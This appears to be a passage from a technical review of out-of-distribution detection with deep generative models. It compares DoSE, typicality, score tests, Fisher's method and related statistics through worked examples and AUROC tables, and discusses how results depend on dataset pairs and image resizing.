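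| Input | Sum of log-densities | Sum of densities |
|---|---|---|
| A (1.5, 1.5) | −4.09 | 0.259 |
| B (0, 6) | −19.84 | 0.399 |

Adding the logarithms of the densities correctly flags B. Adding the densities themselves makes B look more normal than A, because B's ordinary first value makes up for its impossible second one. An input then gets a very low score only if every statistic is unusual.

The sum of densities also depends on how widely each statistic's values spread. A statistic whose values span 40 nats has densities 35 times as high as one whose values span 1,400 nats, so it would dominate the total. In the sum of logarithms, rescaling a statistic only adds a constant to every score.

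The published numbers probably come from the sum of logarithms. Morningstar and colleagues add log-densities in their robustness experiment, and Bomatter and colleagues implemented the method the same way. The formula in the appendix looks like a mistake, but implementing DoSE from it gives a different detector.

### An outlier with an ordinary likelihood

A small example shows how the extra statistics can help. Suppose that a flow's Gaussian term and volume term, after rescaling, are independent standard Gaussians on the training data. The log-likelihood is their sum, with mean 0 and variance 2. Consider two training images and an outlier whose Gaussian term is much too high and whose volume term is much too low.

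| Image | Gaussian term | Volume term | Log-likelihood | Distance from the average (typicality) | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training image | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −3.79 |
| Less common training image | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −7.85 |
| Outlier | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −19.10 |

The outlier's log-likelihood is exactly average, so the typicality test gives it the best possible score. Ranking by likelihood also places it as more normal than the first training image. DoSE detects it because each of the two terms is four standard deviations from its mean, which is rare. Its DoSE score of −19.10 is the sum of −8.92 for each of the two terms and −1.27 for the log-likelihood. Fewer than one training image in 10,000 would score lower.

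On a plot of the log-likelihood's two terms, points with the same log-likelihood lie on a line with a slope of −1. A likelihood threshold splits the plot along one such line. The typicality test accepts every point in the strip between two such lines, however far along the strip it lies. DoSE also rejects points that lie too far toward either end. Morningstar and colleagues found that, in a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 images had shifted along the strip, away from the faces.

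Separating the terms also helps because they may vary on very different scales. If a flow mapped CIFAR-10 perfectly to Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions, the Gaussian term would have a standard deviation of only 39 nats. An outlier whose Gaussian term was 200 nats from the mean would be about five standard deviations away, but the same difference would be too small to notice in a total that varies by 1,400 nats from image to image.

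Including the log-likelihood as a third statistic repeats information from the other two, so the score counts a departure in the total likelihood twice. In the example, an outlier at (2.83, 2.83) therefore gets the same score as the one at (4, −4), although it lies closer to the centre. The double counting makes DoSE relatively less sensitive to outliers that the likelihood misses, which are the kind that motivated the method.

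Fitting a separate density to each statistic can also miss unusual combinations. Suppose the two terms almost always rise and fall together in the training data. An input at (2, −2) then has two fairly ordinary values and an average total, but no training image has that combination. The KDE version gives it an ordinary score, and only a method that uses both terms jointly, like the SVM, could detect it.

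### How far theory guides the choice of statistics

Morningstar and colleagues support the method with a bound. Let p be the true distribution of the data, H its entropy, and q any other distribution over inputs that one might use for scoring. For a single input x drawn from p,

P(|−log q(x) − H| > ε) ≤ (KL(p ‖ q)² + Var[log q(x)]) / ε²

The left side is the probability that a genuine input falls outside the typical set as measured with q. The average of −log q(x) exceeds H by the KL divergence between p and q, so the mean square of the difference between −log q(x) and H is the squared KL divergence plus the variance of −log q(x). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that this difference is large.

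Training a generative model by maximum likelihood lowers the KL divergence but does not directly reduce the variance. For a batch of s inputs, the bound divides the variance by s, which is consistent with the typicality test performing much better on batches of ten than on pairs. For a single input, the bound includes the full variance, and Morningstar and colleagues argue that this makes the likelihood of a trained model a poor choice of q.

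The bound can be very loose. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and a perfect model (q = p), the KL divergence is zero and the variance is 1,536. At ε = 100 nats, the bound allows up to 15% of genuine inputs to fall outside the typical set, but only about 1% do. For ε below 39 nats, the bound exceeds 100%.

A more basic limitation is that the bound does not involve outliers. It limits only how often genuine inputs look atypical (the false alarm rate), so a score could satisfy it and still give every outlier a typical value. The theorem also does not apply directly to the method, because it concerns a distribution q over images, while a KDE is a density over the values of a statistic and would need rescaling to become a distribution over images.

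In practice the bound ruled out only plainly useless choices, such as a statistic that equals 42 for every input or a KDE with zero bandwidth. To compare the serious candidates, Morningstar and colleagues had to replace the unknown entropy H with an estimate from the trained model. Several statistics then came out with indistinguishable values, so they could not tell which was the most informative, and DoSE therefore uses all of them at once. *Forte* (2024), which presents a later detector built on the same idea, lists as a weakness that DoSE offers no way to find out which statistics are informative.

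### The original results

Morningstar and colleagues tested DoSE on 36 combinations of training data and outliers, using β-VAEs for the greyscale images and Glow for the colour images. They applied every method to the same five models per dataset, apart from the extra background models that the likelihood ratio needs. The typicality test ran on single images. These are the AUROC values for the most informative pairs:

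| Pair | Raw likelihood | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | DoSE (KDE) | DoSE (SVM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.064 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.914 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.795 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.323 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
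| CelebA → SVHN | 0.008 | 0.982 | 0.028 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.819 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.503 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, typicality alone raises the AUROC from 0.064 for the raw likelihood to 0.870, and the additional statistics raise it to 0.973. A detector with an AUROC of 0.870 can still miss many outliers when it must raise few false alarms. In the 2019 experiments, with a similar Glow model and a 1% false alarm rate, the typicality test missed more than half of the SVHN batches of size two.

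The additional statistics help most on CelebA → CIFAR-10, the pair on which the typicality test failed. The AUROC rises from 0.634 to 0.861 with separate densities and to 0.949 with the SVM. The SVM's advantage suggests that the two terms together are informative there beyond the value of each alone. On SVHN → CIFAR-10, the SVM does worse than both the KDE and the raw likelihood, so neither version is always preferable.

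Every method is close to chance when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and the outliers come from CIFAR-100. Both datasets come from the same larger collection of small web images, so their low-level properties are nearly identical, and a Glow's likelihood terms may capture little else. Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed the difficulty to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but Morningstar and colleagues point out that the two datasets have different classes.

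Averaged over the whole table, both versions of DoSE have a rank of 1.2, against 2.2 for the raw likelihood and 2.7 for typicality. The average rank doesn't reflect the size of the differences. The raw likelihood beats typicality because of small advantages on easy pairs, such as 0.990 against 0.970, even though it puts the images in CIFAR-10 → SVHN in almost completely the wrong order.

On the hard pairs, all five runs of the KDE version beat all five runs of every competing method. If the methods were equally good and the runs independent, this would happen about once in 252 times. The advantage therefore does not depend on one lucky training run, which was worth checking given what happened with WAIC. It may not carry over to other datasets or other kinds of model, and Bomatter and colleagues later found a much smaller lead over typicality with flow matching.

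The table's results for mirrored faces are hard to take at face value. For the Glow trained on CelebA, DoSE distinguished held-out faces from the same faces mirrored left to right, with an AUROC of 0.945 for the KDE and 0.985 for the SVM. On mirrored CIFAR-10 images it scored 0.507 and 0.502, close to chance, as expected. A mirrored face is still an ordinary face, so the model must have reacted to something other than content. This may be traces of how the photographs were cropped and shrunk, which mirroring would reverse. If so, such traces may also explain some of DoSE's success on other outliers with the CelebA model.

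### A likelihood ratio that changes nothing

In all eight tests with CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC of the likelihood ratio is within 0.001 of the raw likelihood's. A working background model should change the ranking of the images substantially, but here the background term must have been almost constant across images or small compared with the main term.

Ren and colleagues' ratio reached 0.931 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN with a PixelCNN++ and a tuned share of altered pixels. Morningstar and colleagues used Glow and fixed the share at 15%, the middle of the recommended range. On Fashion-MNIST → MNIST, the ratio scored 0.994 in Ren and colleagues' paper but 0.503 in Morningstar and colleagues' paper. There it also scored 0.501 on Gaussian noise, which the raw likelihood detects almost perfectly.

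Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the likelihood ratio may suit autoregressive models such as PixelCNN++ better, because these can separate background from content more cleanly. Joshua Dillon and Balaji Lakshminarayanan are authors of both papers, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely. But the table compares DoSE with a version of the ratio that did not work, so the ratio's average rank of 4.19 is little evidence of how well the method can perform. DoSE's lead over the original likelihood ratio on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, 0.973 against 0.931, is much smaller than the lead in the table. The table also leaves out the file-compressor score, which came even closer to DoSE.

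### Adding useless and misleading statistics

Since theory did not identify the best statistics, Morningstar and colleagues tested how much harm bad ones do. They added the log-densities of invented statistics to the DoSE scores for Fashion-MNIST → MNIST.

In the first test, each new statistic was random noise with the same distribution for clothing and digits. Adding 10,000 of these lowered the AUROC by about 1%, and adding 300,000 lowered it by 0.04, which still left DoSE ahead of the competing methods. In the second test, each new statistic was as misleading as possible, because every digit received the most typical value. About 100 of these noticeably reduced the AUROC of the KDE version, about 20 were enough for the SVM version, and roughly 300 brought DoSE below the competing methods. The DoSE paper concludes that there may be no strong need to choose the statistics carefully.

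This conclusion depends on the pair of datasets. In the first test, the log-density of each useless statistic varies from image to image with a variance of ½, so 10,000 of them add noise with a standard deviation of about 71 nats to every score. The AUROC can stay near 0.99 only if most digits score hundreds of nats below the clothing. Gaps that large are plausible on this pair, where DoSE starts at an AUROC of 0.998, because the density estimate falls steeply outside the range of the training data.

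Useless statistics lower the AUROC far more when the gaps are smaller. In the worked example above, the outlier at (4, −4) scored about 14.5 nats below the average training image. Adding 100 useless statistics would lower the AUROC for outliers like it from almost 1 to about 0.92, and adding 10,000 would lower it to about 0.56.

Misleading statistics are also a more realistic problem than the test suggests. Each one gives the digits an average advantage of half a nat, so 100 of them add up to 50 nats, and about 29 would erase a gap of 14.5 nats. Real statistics can mislead in the same way when outliers cluster at the most common value, as the log-likelihood did for the CIFAR-10 images under the CelebA model. Histograms by Morningstar and colleagues show that, for the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, the log-likelihoods of inliers and outliers often overlap heavily, while the rate separates them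 much better. The other statistics could easily outweigh the log-likelihood there, but on a pair like CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, none of the three Glow statistics has much signal.

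## Which other statistics have been tried, and how are they best combined?

The three Glow statistics in DoSE are all parts of the log-likelihood, and on CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 none of them separates inliers from outliers well. Researchers have since tried statistics based on the gradient of the likelihood, the model's prediction errors and the latent code. They have also tried other ways to combine several statistics into one score, and a few experiments compare these methods on the same statistics.

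### The score test

Training moves a model's parameters to a point where no small change would raise the average log-likelihood of the training images, so the gradients of the individual images' log-likelihoods with respect to the parameters average to roughly zero. An unfamiliar image can still have a large gradient, so one more training step on that image would change the model a lot.

The statistician C. R. Rao built a test on this idea in 1948. His score statistic is

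S(x) = gᵀ I⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the parameters. I is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g gᵀ over the model's own samples, and it puts the parameters on a common scale. Suppose a model has two parameters whose squared gradients are typically 9 and 0.01, and an image has gradients of 3 and 0.2. The squared length of the gradient is 9.04, and nearly all of it comes from the first parameter, whose gradient is perfectly ordinary. Ignoring any correlation between the parameters, the score statistic is 9/9 + 0.04/0.01 = 5, and most of it comes from the second parameter, whose gradient is twice its usual size.

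The full matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, far too many for a deep network. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, keep only the diagonal and estimate it from the squared gradients of the training images. Even this crude scaling raised the AUROC from 0.101 for the plain length of the gradient to 0.986 for the score statistic, on SVHN → CIFAR-10 with a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of codes.

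The score test has been combined with the typicality test because each misses outliers that the other can catch. Suppose a model has learned the mean of a standard Gaussian. A point at the origin has a score statistic of zero, the lowest possible value, so the score test misses it, but the typicality test flags it. The typicality test misses a pair of images drawn from the same Gaussian with every value made positive, because each image still has an ordinary length. The score statistic of a pair is the squared length of the sum of the two images. In 3,072 dimensions, it averages about 10,050 for the positive images and 6,144 for genuine samples.

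The second case needs a batch of at least two images. For a single image in this example, both statistics depend only on the distance from the origin, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to provide independent information. Any advantage on single images must come from the millions of parameters in a real network.

### Joining two tests by Fisher's method

A p-value puts any statistic on a scale from 0 to 1. Here it is the share of held-out training images whose statistic is at least as large as that of the new input, so a low value marks an outlier. R. A. Fisher's method from 1925 combines k of them into

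X² = −2 Σ ln pⱼ

If the tests are independent and the input is genuine, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For two tests, the combined p-value is p₁p₂ (1 − ln p₁p₂).

Suppose an image has a p-value of 0.04 on the typicality test and 0.10 on the score test. Then X² = −2 (ln 0.04 + ln 0.10) = 11.04, and the combined p-value is 0.004 × 6.52, or about 0.026. The combined test flags the image at a 3% threshold, although neither test does alone.

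The calculation is wrong if the tests are not independent. In the extreme case where both tests always give the same p-value, X² reaches 11.04 whenever that value is below √0.004, which happens for 6.3% of genuine images instead of 2.6%. A threshold meant to produce 1% false alarms would produce 3.6%. If the tests tend to disagree, the detector produces fewer false alarms than intended.

For a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, Bergamin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.014 between the score and typicality statistics. That is weak evidence of independence, because uncorrelated statistics can still be dependent. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, the correlation for single images is only about 0.02, yet the score statistic completely determines the typicality statistic. Their better evidence is that, for the same model, the values of X² on held-out images followed the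 expected chi-squared curve.

Other rules are designed for dependent tests. One, the harmonic mean of the p-values, gives 0.057 in the example. It did worse than Fisher's method for four of the five models that the group trained on Fashion-MNIST.

The table gives AUROC values for single images. The last column uses the same two statistics but combines them as DoSE does, by adding the logarithms of two kernel density estimates.

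| Pair | Model | Typicality | Score test | Fisher's method | Density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | Glow | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Glow | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Hierarchical VAE | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
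| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

Fisher's method does best when both tests work and neither is much better than the other. In the second row, typicality does worse than chance, and including it makes the combination worse than the score test alone.

For CIFAR-10 → SVHN, Fisher's method had a higher AUROC than the density estimate with all five models, by about 0.02 on average. Its AUROC differed by twice that much, 0.868 versus 0.828, between two checkpoints from the same Glow training run with the same log-likelihood on test images. Most of this difference came from the score test, whose AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.689.

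The group also ran DoSE with its original statistics on eight combinations of model and dataset pair. DoSE did better on four and the group's own method on the other four. Their DoSE reached 0.782 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN with Glow, far below the 0.973 that Morningstar and colleagues reported with their own Glow models.

P-values can also be used with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false alarms in a large collection. It sorts the p-values of all n inputs, finds the largest rank k at which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/n, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. On average, the share of flagged inputs that are genuine then stays below α. The procedure worked for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, but for a model trained on CIFAR-10 it flagged only five images at any α below 0.2, all of them genuine.

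### One gradient norm per layer

Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, also use gradients but treat the network's layers separately. Their Glow has about 44 million parameters, so the full Fisher information matrix would take up roughly 7,700 terabytes. In the parts they could compute, the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others. Gradient sizes differed between layers by orders of magnitude, so a few layers dominate the length of the whole gradient.

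Their method takes five steps:

1. Compute the log-likelihood of an image and its gradient with respect to every parameter.
2. For each layer, add up the squared gradients of its parameters and take the logarithm.
3. Repeat this for a set of held-out training images, and record the mean and standard deviation of the result for each layer.
4. For a new image, compute the normal density of each layer's value.
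5. Multiply the densities, or equivalently add their logarithms. A low total marks an outlier.

Up to a constant, the total is minus half the sum of the squared z-scores, where a z-score is a layer's distance from its mean in standard deviations. This is DoSE's rule with a normal curve in place of the kernel density estimate and with 1,353 statistics, one for each layer of the Glow. An unusually small gradient lowers an image's total as much as an unusually large one.

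One theoretical argument for using gradients is that, unlike likelihoods, they don't depend on how an image's pixels encode colour. Dauncey and colleagues calculated how much the log-likelihoods of 20 CIFAR-10 images would change if the same model described them by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. The change ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, while the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN that started this line of research is about 1.07. Re-encoding adds a term to the log-likelihood that depends on the image but not on the model's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient with respect to those parameters.

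They tested all 20 ordered pairs of five image collections, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. With Glow and single images, the mean AUROC was 0.852, against 0.726 for the typicality test. More than half of that gain comes from the four pairs in which Glow trained on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN the two methods scored nearly the same, 0.875 and 0.860. On ImageNet → CelebA both failed, scoring 0.300 and 0.286.

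With diffusion models, the gain from gradient norms nearly disappeared, with a mean of 0.726 against 0.704 for typicality. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, gradient norms reached only 0.557, against 0.901 for typicality. Approximating a diffusion model's log-likelihood takes about a minute per image, so the group used the gradient of a single denoising step. They suspect that Glow does better because it has 1,353 layers, against 276 in the diffusion model. With a VAE that produced incoherent samples, both methods were close to chance on most pairs.

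### Do the model's errors look like noise?

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) tests for outliers by checking for patterns in the prediction errors of an autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++. If the model is good, its errors on an image from the training distribution should contain no pattern, because a pattern would have helped it predict. On an image from a different distribution, the errors may still contain recognisable structure.

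They subtract the predicted mean from each value and divide by the standard deviation that the errors usually have. For genuine images the resulting sequence should be white noise, meaning that its values have a variance of one and no correlation with each other. The test uses the Box–Pierce statistic from time series analysis:

Q = d Σ ρ̂ₗ²

Here d is the number of values in the image, and ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between values l places apart in the sequence. Wang and colleagues include only the distances between pixels in the same column. In a 32×32 colour image, these are the 12 multiples of 96 up to 1,200.

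For white noise, Q averages about 12, with a standard deviation of about 5. If the errors of neighbouring pixels in a column have a correlation of 0.1, that distance alone adds about 31 (3,072 × 0.01) to Q, so the test can detect patterns too faint to see.

It needs only the model's predicted mean for each value, which is easier to learn than a full density. It also catches outliers that a test of length misses, because a sequence can have the expected length and still repeat itself every two values.

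| Pair | Likelihood, PixelCNN++ | White noise test, PixelCNN++ | Likelihood, linear model | White noise test, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The linear model predicts each value as a weighted sum of the earlier ones, which amounts to fitting a single Gaussian to the whole dataset. Its likelihood fails on house numbers, as a deep network's does, but its white noise test beats the deep network's on three of the four pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that these pairs differ mostly in low-level texture, which a detector can pick up without recognising anything in the images.

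A harder benchmark uses CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for CIFAR-10, excluding vehicles and all animals except insects. On it, the white noise test scored 0.58 with PixelCNN++ and 0.60 with the linear model. The test scored 0.84 with the linear model applied to a VAE's reconstruction errors, while the VAE's likelihood scored 0.51. The errors presumably contain more of what the VAE has not learned, because the content it can reconstruct has been removed.

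### Testing the latent code as a sample

A flow should map genuine images to standard Gaussian noise. The annulus method of Nalisnick and colleagues checks only whether the latent code has the right length, and many codes of that length don't resemble Gaussian noise. For example, a code of 3,072 numbers that are each 1 or −1 has exactly the right length, √3072.

Bomatter and colleagues use more of the code by testing whether its values follow a standard bell curve and are independent of each other. The numbers in a standard Gaussian vector are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the code of one image can be treated as a sample of 3,072 draws, which is large enough for ordinary statistical tests.

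The Anderson–Darling statistic can be used to answer the first question. It compares the share of values below each point with the share that the bell curve predicts, giving extra weight to differences in the tails. It averages about 1 for Gaussian noise, and would rise to about 9 if the standard deviation were 10% too large or too small. The code made of 1s and −1s would score far higher.

Sorting discards the order of the values, so a code of perfect Gaussian values in ascending order would pass. The other statistic depends on that order. It uses a Fourier transform to split the code into frequencies, measures the power at each one, and divides the standard deviation of these powers by their mean. White noise gives a value of 1. A regular pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies, which raises the value. If one pattern carried 5% of the total power, the value would be about 2.2.

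To combine the two, Bomatter and colleagues convert each statistic into a quantile, the share of held-out training images with a lower value, and take the larger quantile as the score. An image is an outlier if it looks extreme on either test. This favours different images than Fisher's method does, as the following combined p-values for two independent tests show:

| p-values of the two tests | Fisher's method | Larger quantile |
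|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 0.005 and 0.40 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 0.0005 and 0.80 | 0.0035 | 0.0010 |

Fisher's method is more sensitive when both tests give an image a slightly unusual score, and the larger quantile is more sensitive when only one does. The usual formulas for both methods assume that the tests are independent. When the tests overlap, Fisher's method causes too many false alarms and the larger quantile causes too few. Bomatter and colleagues saw too few false alarms when they combined two tests that both measure departures from the bell curve.

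Their remedy works for any combining rule and does not assume independence. They split the held-out images in half, compute the quantiles on one half, and use the other to find how often genuine images reach each combined score. The measured false alarm rates were close to the intended ones, but the proven bound is much looser. With 5,000 held-out images and a target of 1%, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the rate stays below about 16%.

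In CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with 19 artificial corruptions, the Anderson–Darling statistic was better at detecting changes in brightness, and the frequency statistic was better at detecting motion blur and pixelation. Across all corruptions, the combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality. Its lowest AUROC was 0.60, on reduced contrast, where DoSE reached 0.70.

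The method also has a known source of false alarms. The flow maps large areas of constant background to noise that still shows the shape of the background, even in CIFAR-10 images. The Anderson–Darling statistic then flags a genuine CIFAR-10 image because of an error in the model.

### Reconstruction errors, batches and circuits

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a flow is exactly invertible only in theory. Mapping an image to its code and back introduces rounding errors, which the inverse network can amplify, especially for images unlike the training data. The distance between the original and the reconstructed image can therefore serve as an outlier score.

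They build typicality into this score by moving the code z before mapping it back. The size of the shift is

λ ((‖z‖ − √d) / √d)²

where λ is a constant that the user chooses, and the shift points towards the typical length √d. With 3,072 dimensions, a code of length 30 moves 22 times as far as one of length 50, so its reconstruction is much worse. This rule joins two statistics without treating them as separate tests, but nothing in the training data determines the best λ. The group reports a mean AUROC above 0.95 with models trained on full-size ImageNet photographs.

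Other methods use information from a whole batch. Networks with batch normalization rescale their internal activations using the current batch's mean and variance during training, and stored averages afterwards. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) found that switching a trained model back to the training setting sharply lowers the likelihood it assigns to a batch of outliers. The signal comes from the batch as a whole, so a single outlier among genuine images should be harder to find.

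*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from August 2026, uses many statistics from a different kind of model, a probabilistic circuit. This model builds a distribution over many variables by repeatedly multiplying and averaging simple distributions over single variables. Every node in the circuit is itself a distribution over some of the variables, so one pass through the circuit gives a likelihood at every node. The method averages each node's likelihood over a batch and measures how far the averages are from their expected values, which it can calculate exactly from the circuit without held-out data.

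On five tabular datasets, with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the test detected 4% of single outliers, which is no better than guessing. With 100 inputs per batch, it detected 98.7% of outlier batches, while typicality detected 60.8%. Because the threshold is calculated from the circuit alone, the test also reacts to flaws in the circuit. It raised false alarms on 82% of genuine batches of 1,000 full-resolution MNIST images.

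### How much depends on the combining rule?

Three groups have each compared rules for combining a fixed set of statistics. The table shows DoSE's rule, which adds log-densities, alongside the alternative each group tried.

| Statistics | Test | Adding log-densities | Alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality and score test (Bergamin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 → SVHN, Glow | 0.851 | 0.868 (Fisher's method) |
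| Two noise statistics (Bomatter and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 → SVHN, flow matching | 0.915 | 0.946 (larger quantile) |
| Two noise statistics (Bomatter and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 → CelebA, flow matching | 0.615 | 0.671 (larger quantile) |
| Gradient norms of 1,353 layers (Dauncey and colleagues) | Mean of 20 pairs, Glow | 0.852 | 0.790 (Fisher's method) |

The rules in the first three rows treat only large values as suspicious, because in theory outliers should have large values of these statistics. A density estimate also penalises unusually small values, including those of genuine images whose latent code happens to fit the bell curve unusually well. The larger quantile cannot simply replace the density estimate for DoSE's own statistics, because an outlier's log-likelihood can be too high or too low.

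In the last row, Fisher's method had no such advantage because Dauncey and colleagues used two-sided p-values, which are also low for unusually small gradients. It did worse than the densities on all 20 pairs, although one pair, ImageNet → GTSRB, accounts for more than 40% of the difference. They suggest that the densities are better suited to the strong correlation between neighbouring layers.

Another possible reason is that Fisher's method gives small deviations more weight relative to large ones. Compared with a perfectly average layer, a layer three standard deviations from its mean adds nine times as much to the density score as a layer one standard deviation away, but only about five times as much to the Fisher score. Across 1,353 layers, the many small deviations of ordinary images could therefore hide a few large ones under Fisher's method.

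The choice of statistics had a larger effect than the choice of rule. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN with the same flow-matching model, DoSE with its usual likelihood statistics reached an AUROC of 0.802. Replacing these with the two noise statistics but keeping DoSE's rule raised it to 0.915, and changing the rule as well raised it to 0.946. The new statistics account for more than three quarters of the improvement, and for nearly the same share on CIFAR-10 → CelebA.

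Adding statistics can also make a detector worse. Bergamin and colleagues trained five hierarchical VAEs on Fashion-MNIST and tested them on MNIST. The score test alone averaged 0.953, and typicality was at chance. Combining the two lowered the average to 0.922 with Fisher's method and to 0.938 with density estimates. In the probabilistic circuit, adding the likelihoods of the multiplying nodes to those of the other nodes cut the detection rate for batches of ten from 36.9% to 17.7%. The absolute rates are uncertain because the paper's main results give 71.6%, not 36.9%, for what appears to be the same detector without the added nodes. However, the added nodes lowered detection at every batch size.

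These results favour combining a few statistics that measure different things and that outliers should shift in a known direction, then setting the threshold by computing the combined score on held-out images. Held-out images can show whether two statistics overlap and how often the detector raises false alarms, but not which statistics will react to outliers. The statistics therefore have to be chosen based on an argument about the model, such as the requirement that a flow turn genuine images into independent Gaussian noise.

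## How far do the benchmark gains depend on the choice of dataset pair?

DoSE did much worse when a second group ran it. Morningstar and colleagues had used Glow for colour images. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues reran the kernel density version of DoSE and the typicality test on flow-matching models. The table gives the AUROC on the six dataset pairs that both groups tested.

| Pair | Raw likelihood, 2020 | Raw likelihood, 2026 | Typicality, 2020 | Typicality, 2026 | DoSE, 2020 | DoSE, 2026 |
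|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.870 | 0.790 | 0.973 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.914 | 0.496 | 0.848 | 0.421 | 0.976 | 0.432 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.988 | 0.984 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.728 | 0.634 | 0.688 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.008 | 0.179 | 0.982 | 0.656 | over 0.99 | 0.776 |

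Little changed for the models trained on SVHN, where the raw likelihood already works. On the other four pairs, DoSE's score fell by between 0.14 and 0.54. Its average over the six pairs fell from 0.965 to 0.785, while typicality's fell from 0.884 to 0.751, so DoSE's lead over this simpler test shrank from 0.081 to 0.034. In the rerun, DoSE was slightly worse than the raw likelihood on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, whichever of the two the models were trained on.

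Typicality gets a score below 0.5 when the outliers cluster more tightly around the average log-likelihood than the genuine images do. Bomatter and colleagues suggest that this happens on CIFAR-10 → CelebA. They measured a score of 0.42, which is what typicality would get if the log-likelihoods of both datasets were Gaussian with the same mean and CelebA's standard deviation were 78% of CIFAR-10's.

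### What changed between the two runs

The two groups used different models and trained them differently. Bomatter and colleagues also fitted DoSE's density estimates to 10,000 randomly chosen training images, which makes the kernels about a third wider than with 45,000. Each group also made its own 32×32 version of CelebA, whose original photographs are much larger.

We can rule out only the data used for the density estimate as the main cause. Bomatter and colleagues found that using a subset of that data made little difference, and refitting on held-out images changed DoSE's score from 0.802 to 0.812 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN and from 0.432 to 0.429 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA.

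The type of model does not seem to be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10 → CelebA, Dauncey and colleagues measured 0.368 for typicality with Glow and 0.341 with a diffusion model. Both are close to the 0.421 from flow matching and far from the original 0.848, which also came from Glow. Bergamin and colleagues reran DoSE with Glow and got only 0.782 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. So the high original figures depend on something more specific than using Glow, such as how the group trained its models or prepared its images, but nobody has varied these one at a time.

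The raw likelihood scores about the same on CIFAR-10 → SVHN with all three models, at 0.064 and 0.075 with the two Glow models from the DoSE and WAIC papers and 0.105 with flow matching. On CIFAR-10 → CelebA, the same models gave 0.914, 0.756 and 0.496. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are already 32×32, but CelebA faces have to be cropped and shrunk. Differences in how each group did this would produce this pattern, although differences between the models could also contribute.

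### Resizing can decide the result

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) shows how large the effect of resizing can be. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps, and running the process in reverse turns an image into noise. The paper's score is computed from six statistics of this path and, like DoSE, measures how common their values are among the in-distribution training images. The method uses the same diffusion model for every dataset, so all images must match its input size.

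One of their models takes 64×64 images. The obvious way to prepare the data, enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 and shrinking CelebA photographs, lets a detector separate the two sets by sharpness alone. Three quarters of the pixels in an enlarged image are interpolated from their neighbours, which makes it blurry, while a shrunken photograph stays sharp.

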